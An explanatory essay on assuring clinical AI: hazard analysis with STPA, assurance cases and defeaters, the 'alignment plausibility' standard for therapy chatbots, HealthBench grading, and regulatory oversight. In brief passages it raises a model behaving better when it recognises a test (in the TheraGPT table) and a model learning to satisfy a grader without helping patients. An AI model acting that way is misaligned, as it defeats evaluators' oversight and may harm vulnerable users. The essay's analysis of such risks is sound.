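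Dantas and colleagues did not measure effects on patients either. They argue that it is hard to link a requirement to a clinical result because many later decisions about data, design and implementation also affect the result. They suggest comparing participatory projects with conventional ones. A simple comparison could mislead, since organisations that consult patients may also be better funded or more careful in other ways. A stronger test would give two teams the same task and budget, have only one work with patients, and randomly assign wards to use one team's tool or the other's. The result might still reflect a difference in skill between the teams, so researchers would have to repeat the test with several pairs of teams.

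## Assurance: showing that a deployed system meets its requirements

A hospital can rarely wait for studies like these before deciding whether to switch a system on. It has to judge from the requirements, the test results and what its staff know about the wards. Two methods from safety engineering can help. Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for ways in which people and machines can cause harm together even if each does its job. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting.

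### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Many older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts and ask how each part could fail. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that this misses a growing class of accidents in which no part fails. In one of its examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device worked as designed, but it also disabled the company's cars when they were aboard moving car ferries in Washington State, and the ferries were stuck until tow trucks arrived.

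STPA has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses, meaning anything the stakeholders find unacceptable. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and turn each hazard round into a constraint that the system has to satisfy.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
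3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, take it at the wrong moment, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out why this might happen. Often a person or program is acting on a wrong picture of the situation.

### One night on the ward

This invented example concerns the hospital's overnight warning software.

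- **02:10.** The software correctly puts a patient at high risk. It sends an alert to the nurse's phone and marks the patient in red on the doctor's list.
- **02:11.** The nurse, who is helping someone else, taps "acknowledge". As designed, this silences the alert for an hour and turns the entry on the doctor's list grey.
- **02:15.** The doctor sees the grey entry, concludes that someone is dealing with the patient, and leaves for another ward.
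- **02:30.** The nurse finds that the patient's blood pressure has dropped. The alert went to the doctor too, so the nurse assumes that the doctor is on the way.
- **03:11.** The alert sounds again. By now the patient needs intensive care.

The prediction was right, the message arrived at once, the silencing function met its specification, and the nurse responded within a minute. If the hospital judged the software by how quickly nurses acknowledge alerts, it would count this alert as a success.

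| STPA term | In this example |
|---|---|
| Loss | A patient suffers harm that earlier treatment would have prevented |
| Hazard | A patient who is getting worse goes more than 30 minutes without seeing a doctor |
| Constraint | A doctor must see every such patient within 30 minutes, and someone must find out if this has not happened |
| Unsafe action | The software turns the entry grey before a doctor has seen the patient |
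| Cause | The nurse meant "I have seen the alert", but the doctor understood "someone is treating this patient" |
| New requirement | The entry stays red until a doctor records a visit, and after 20 minutes the software phones the doctor |

The new requirement needs the same analysis. For example, the phone call might interrupt a doctor who is resuscitating another patient, so the hospital has to decide who takes the call in that case.

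### What STPA has found in medicine

*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Massachusetts General Hospital applied STPA to a treatment in which staff make a new radiation plan from a scan taken during the session. The team identified 119 control actions and 496 ways these could be unsafe. Most involved interactions between staff and the system rather than system failures. The causes listed most often were distraction or forgetting (20%), rushing (17%) and poor training (16%). These percentages describe what the team thought could go wrong, not errors it counted.

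The hospital then introduced a team meeting before each treatment and a review by a second physicist afterwards, among other measures. Foote and colleagues could not measure whether these reduced errors, because the hospital was changing its procedures while treatments were under way.

Meetings and reviews depend on people remembering to do things. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) prefer to constrain the machine where they can. They are developing a robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for breast X-rays, when radiation prevents staff from doing so. Many of the hazards they found came from people acting too early or misreading what the robot was doing. Patients would use the robot only once every three years, too rarely for practice to solve this. The design therefore blocks the X-ray until the system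 has confirmed the patient's posture and the radiographer has approved.

A clinician's judgement is harder to constrain. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) analyses how clinicians use AI that reads medical images. It identifies 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, the AI system's explanation is technically correct, but the clinician misreads it because it does not match how clinicians think about the disease. A test of the explanation's accuracy would miss this problem.

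However, some of their constraints are too vague to use, such as the one that clinicians must not rely "too heavily" on the system. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to state the exact condition when describing a hazard rather than use words like "unsafe", and "too heavily" is vague in the same way.

Hagiwara and colleagues also built a prototype that scores how well different methods of explaining a diagnosis agree, from 0 to 1. They treat a score of 0.4 or less as a sign of risk. But on 40 test images of skin lesions, the two methods that highlight parts of the image had an average agreement of only 0.13. Most images would therefore trigger a warning, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. The case they use to show the warning's value scored 0.363, nearly three times the average. They have not yet tested the prototype with clinicians.

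STPA also identifies hazards without measuring how much risk they pose. Flehmig and colleagues proposed their STA variable to include interactions between people and technology in risk measurement. STPA cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards either. Foote and colleagues describe another team that used an older method, then checked its analysis against a year of incident reports. Some of the team's concerns had proved irrelevant, and the team had not foreseen several of the failures.

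### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case uses such an analysis to argue for a conclusion. The best-known kind is the safety case, which has to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", according to a standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Developers are supposed to maintain the case from the start of development until the system is retired. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists, among other studies, a safety case for deploying AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer.

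The assurance case starts from a top claim, such as that the overnight software is acceptable on two named wards. Several narrower claims support it. One might be that a doctor sees at least 95% of flagged patients within 30 minutes. The evidence could be 40 drills with simulated alerts in which the doctor always arrived in time. The argument is the reason this evidence supports the claim, for instance that the drills took place at random times on ordinary nights.

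A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, last month's records might show that doctors reached only 80% of flagged patients in time.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps someone had warned the doctors about the drills.
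- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the two. The drill results may be accurate, but if two doctors were on duty each time and there is usually only one, they say little about a normal night.

Another undercutting defeater is that the sample is too small. If doctors really arrived in time for only 93% of alerts, a run of 40 successes would still happen about once in 18 attempts. To rule out a rate below 95% with the usual 95% confidence, the hospital would need 59 successes in a row.

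People who write an assurance case usually want the system to go ahead, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that confirmation bias can affect their search for defeaters. STPA scenarios are a good place to start looking for defeaters, since each describes a way the system could cause harm while appearing to work.

### Alignment plausibility

An assurance case is harder to write for a chatbot that talks to patients by itself, because the chatbot can say almost anything and no clinician checks each reply. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes a standard for such systems, with mental health as its main example. It cites survey findings that around half of LLM users with an ongoing mental health condition turn to these models for help.

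Williams and colleagues note that a developer can argue that a system is safe because it is incapable of causing harm, because external controls prevent it from doing so, or because people can trust it not to. A therapy chatbot is plainly capable of harm. Filters can block a dangerous message, but they cannot catch harm that builds up over weeks of individually acceptable messages. That leaves trust, which they consider the hardest of the three to establish.

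Alignment plausibility is modeled on biological plausibility. A company seeking approval for a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for example, explains how the device's light signal tracks blood flow, which makes it more believable that good test results reflect a real causal link and not a coincidence. Alignment plausibility would similarly require a developer to explain why its system should behave well, at three levels that correspond to how society assures the conduct of human therapists.

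Therapists follow professional codes. Developers would work with the relevant professions and people who have used mental health services to write a counterpart for the AI system, a "clinical constitution" describing how it should behave in clinical situations. The constitution would allow for different schools of therapy and different cultures.

**Training.** Therapists spend years learning to apply their codes. To train a model to apply its constitution, developers would choose text that does not stigmatise mental illness and have clinicians help judge the model's answers. In current practice, another AI model often does much of the judging. Williams and colleagues worry that this second model may share the faults it is supposed to correct, so that even an excellent constitution could lose its effect.

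**Oversight.** Even experienced therapists regularly discuss their cases with a supervisor, who can notice when their practice is drifting. The equivalent for a chatbot is to monitor conversations over weeks or months for signs of problems, such as a user's growing dependence, and to have a procedure for acting on them. Williams and colleagues regard oversight as perhaps the least developed level. Because a person or another AI system would have to examine very private conversations, users would need to know about the monitoring and agree to it.

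### Why "be helpful" is not enough

Suppose someone who had a panic attack on a bus asks a chatbot whether it would be all right to walk to work from now on. A therapist would often acknowledge the fear and suggest a very short bus ride, because avoiding the bus brings relief, which makes the next journey more frightening. The obvious answer is yes, because walking is healthy. That answer is honest, does no harm by itself, and is what the person hoped to hear, but it encourages them to keep avoiding the bus.

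A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest could give the first answer without breaking any of its principles. Raters comparing the two answers might well prefer it, because they would not see the person give up trains and then lifts over the following months. Williams and colleagues therefore want the constitution to state explicitly that a model should gently challenge distorted beliefs and withhold reassurance that encourages avoidance.

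Professional codes and therapeutic frameworks already contain necessary values such as autonomy and long-term wellbeing, but these are nearly as general as "be helpful". Human therapists learn from training and supervision what such values require when a particular patient with panic attacks asks about taking a bus. A clinical constitution would have to put much of that knowledge into words, which is a large task. It would also need exceptions. If the person's "panic attack" included chest pain during exercise, the model should advise them to see a doctor, not to take a short bus ride.

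### TheraGPT, from the top claim to the evidence

Williams and colleagues illustrate the proposal with an assurance case for TheraGPT, a fictional therapy product. The top claim is that people can trust TheraGPT to benefit its users and not harm them. Three claims support it, one for each level. Each divides into narrower claims, which need evidence from methods, procedures and evaluations of the product as a whole, including its filters and interface. The table applies this structure to the example of avoidance, with invented evidence and defeaters.

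| Main claim | Narrower claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values are right | The constitution says when to withhold reassurance | Therapists and former patients approve the rule in 50 sample cases | Therapists from another culture find it harmful |
| Training instils them | TheraGPT breaks the rule in under 5% of test conversations | Clinicians score 400 long conversations with simulated patients | TheraGPT behaves better when it recognises a test |
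| Oversight catches problems | Reviewers notice growing avoidance within four weeks | They find 18 of 20 planted examples | Users who get worse leave, so reviewers never see them |

In the fictional case, problems that oversight detects lead to changes at the other two levels. If users become more and more avoidant even though TheraGPT follows the rule, the developer should reconsider the rule. If TheraGPT is breaking the rule, the problem is in the training.

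Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) show how a developer could obtain the second kind of evidence. They had six AI agents act as psychotherapists for simulated patients with alcohol use disorder, whose thoughts and feelings changed during therapy, and assessed the quality of care and the risks. Such tests can reveal gradual harm before any real patient suffers it. But in the UK chatbot experiment, simulated patients behaved much more uniformly than real people, so good results in simulation would not be enough on their own.

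Williams and colleagues argue that the three main claims are each necessary and together sufficient for the top claim. They may be enough to show that harm is unlikely, but they probably don't show that users benefit. TheraGPT could have excellent values, follow them faithfully and have attentive supervisors, and its users might still feel no better than people who had kept a diary.

### Physician-written scoring criteria

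Developers can already bring clinical standards into their tests with HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians helped write its scoring criteria. It has 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A criterion might add points for advising emergency care or deduct them for false certainty. An AI model grades the responses, and it agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another.

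Agreement among physicians is limited. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Differences in how strictly individual physicians judged explained little of this disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

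Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling these information gaps to make the scores more consistent. This would help only a little, since such gaps explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It could also make the test less realistic, because real patients often leave out what a doctor needs to know, as the UK participants did.

*GAPS* (2025) raises a different objection, that HealthBench does not link its criteria to medical guidelines or to the strength of the evidence behind them. A high score may therefore show that an answer matches the opinions of the physicians who wrote the criteria, rather than the best available evidence. *GAPS* proposes a benchmark that derives its criteria from guidelines automatically. This makes the source of each criterion easier to check, but guidelines probably contain less about how to answer a frightened person than about which drug to prescribe.

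In April 2026, OpenAI introduced *HealthBench Professional*, a successor to HealthBench for clinical work. It covers medical consultations, documentation and research, and at least three physicians write and revise the criteria for each example. OpenAI chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its own models, so the scores do not measure how often those models make mistakes in everyday use.

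Physicians also influence the product more directly. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Its network of physicians reviews sample answers, describes ideal behaviour and points out recurring problems, which OpenAI says helps it keep improving the model's responses. However, if a developer rewards a model in training for meeting written criteria, the criteria become a proxy for what helps patients, and the model may learn to satisfy the grader without helping them.

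Both benchmarks provide evidence for part of the training claim, but they score responses within one conversation, so they cannot show whether a user has become more dependent or more fearful over three months. The developer has to study users over time to find that out.

### Does a plausible argument make a trial unnecessary?

Treatments often fail even when the reasoning behind them seems sound. After a heart attack, people with extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two such drugs with a placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

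A therapy chatbot could fail in the same way, by following its constitution closely while its users get worse. Williams and colleagues partly address this by requiring evidence from before and after deployment, rather than asking regulators to accept an argument alone. But they describe this as evidence that the system conforms to its values in practice, which is like showing that a drug suppresses extra heartbeats without showing that it helps patients. They also call for more monitoring of psychological outcomes, but monitoring without a comparison group cannot separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery. Mateen also worked on the Kenyan trial, where good alerts did not lead to a proven benefit for patients.

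A regulator should therefore ask for a controlled trial wherever a company claims that its product improves health. The structured argument is still valuable because it covers things a trial misses. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a trial with 1,000 users will include no such case. A trial also tests only one version of a product, while developers may replace the underlying model several times a year. An account of how the developer sets values, trains the model and supervises it gives a regulator some basis for deciding whether the old results still apply.

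Williams and colleagues concede that the science of alignment is much less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility. They still want regulators to adopt the standard now, because clear expectations would push developers to create the missing methods. Regulators would then raise the threshold as the science improves. But a low initial threshold risks giving weak products official approval. Regulators could reduce this risk by stating publicly which claims still lack good evidence and by limiting the product's use until that evidence exists.

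### Who should review the case?

Williams and colleagues would let developers choose how to measure alignment, though regulators could set minimum expectations. Developers know their systems best, but they profit from a favourable result, so someone independent should at least choose some of the tests and search for defeaters. For a product like TheraGPT, the reviewers should include therapists, people who have used mental health services, and engineers who can examine the training. A hospital would have to review claims about its own wards, because no outside body knows how many doctors are on duty at night.

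Reviewers also need information that only the developer has. A proposed US federal rule, HTI-5, would remove the requirement to publish "model cards", which describe how developers trained and tested the clinical AI in certified patient record systems. The agency proposing it argues that the cards have not proved clinically useful. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), critics warn that the rule would abolish the only federal transparency requirement for such AI. A hospital could still demand the same information in its contract, but a small clinic would have little power to insist on it.

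Australia's regulator can require developers of general-purpose chatbots to show that medical use is safe, so it will need a way to judge their arguments. In November 2025, the US FDA held a public meeting on generative AI for mental health and invited comments on how to measure the performance of medical AI in real use. Tech Policy Press' *The challenge of evaluating AI products in healthcare* points out that the FDA did not ask for comments on its own processes.

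### When to stop

Approval rests on evidence that can go out of date, so someone has to keep checking it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes ACR Assess-AI, a programme that monitors image-reading AI at many healthcare facilities. When performance drops or results conflict, clinical administrators can review the cases and feed their conclusions back into the monitoring. The paper also covers research in which developers respond to monitoring results by updating the assurance case and repeating the safety evaluation.

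It is best to decide before launch what would trigger such a step, because afterwards the developer has customers and income to lose. For TheraGPT, the rules might be:

- If the developer changes the underlying model, it repeats the tests behind the training claim before releasing the new version.
- If reviewers miss more than two of 20 planted examples of growing avoidance, the developer accepts no new users until it has improved the oversight.
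- If TheraGPT encourages someone to harm themselves, the developer suspends the product the same day and reports the case to the regulator.
- If a controlled trial finds that users do worse than people without TheraGPT, the developer withdraws it.

The third rule suits a product with 2,000 users but would not work for a chatbot that 230 million people consult about health every week, because a failure affecting one user in a million would occur 230 times a week. A regulator would need to set a maximum rate for such failures and require the developer to correct each kind it finds. The regulator would also have to consider what users would do without the chatbot, since some would find better help and others none.

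Withdrawing a product can itself cause harm, particularly if the product has made people dependent on it. When a human therapist has to stop work, a colleague can take over their patients. Before launch, the developer of a therapy chatbot should similarly arrange for a service with human staff to contact at-risk users if the product closes.
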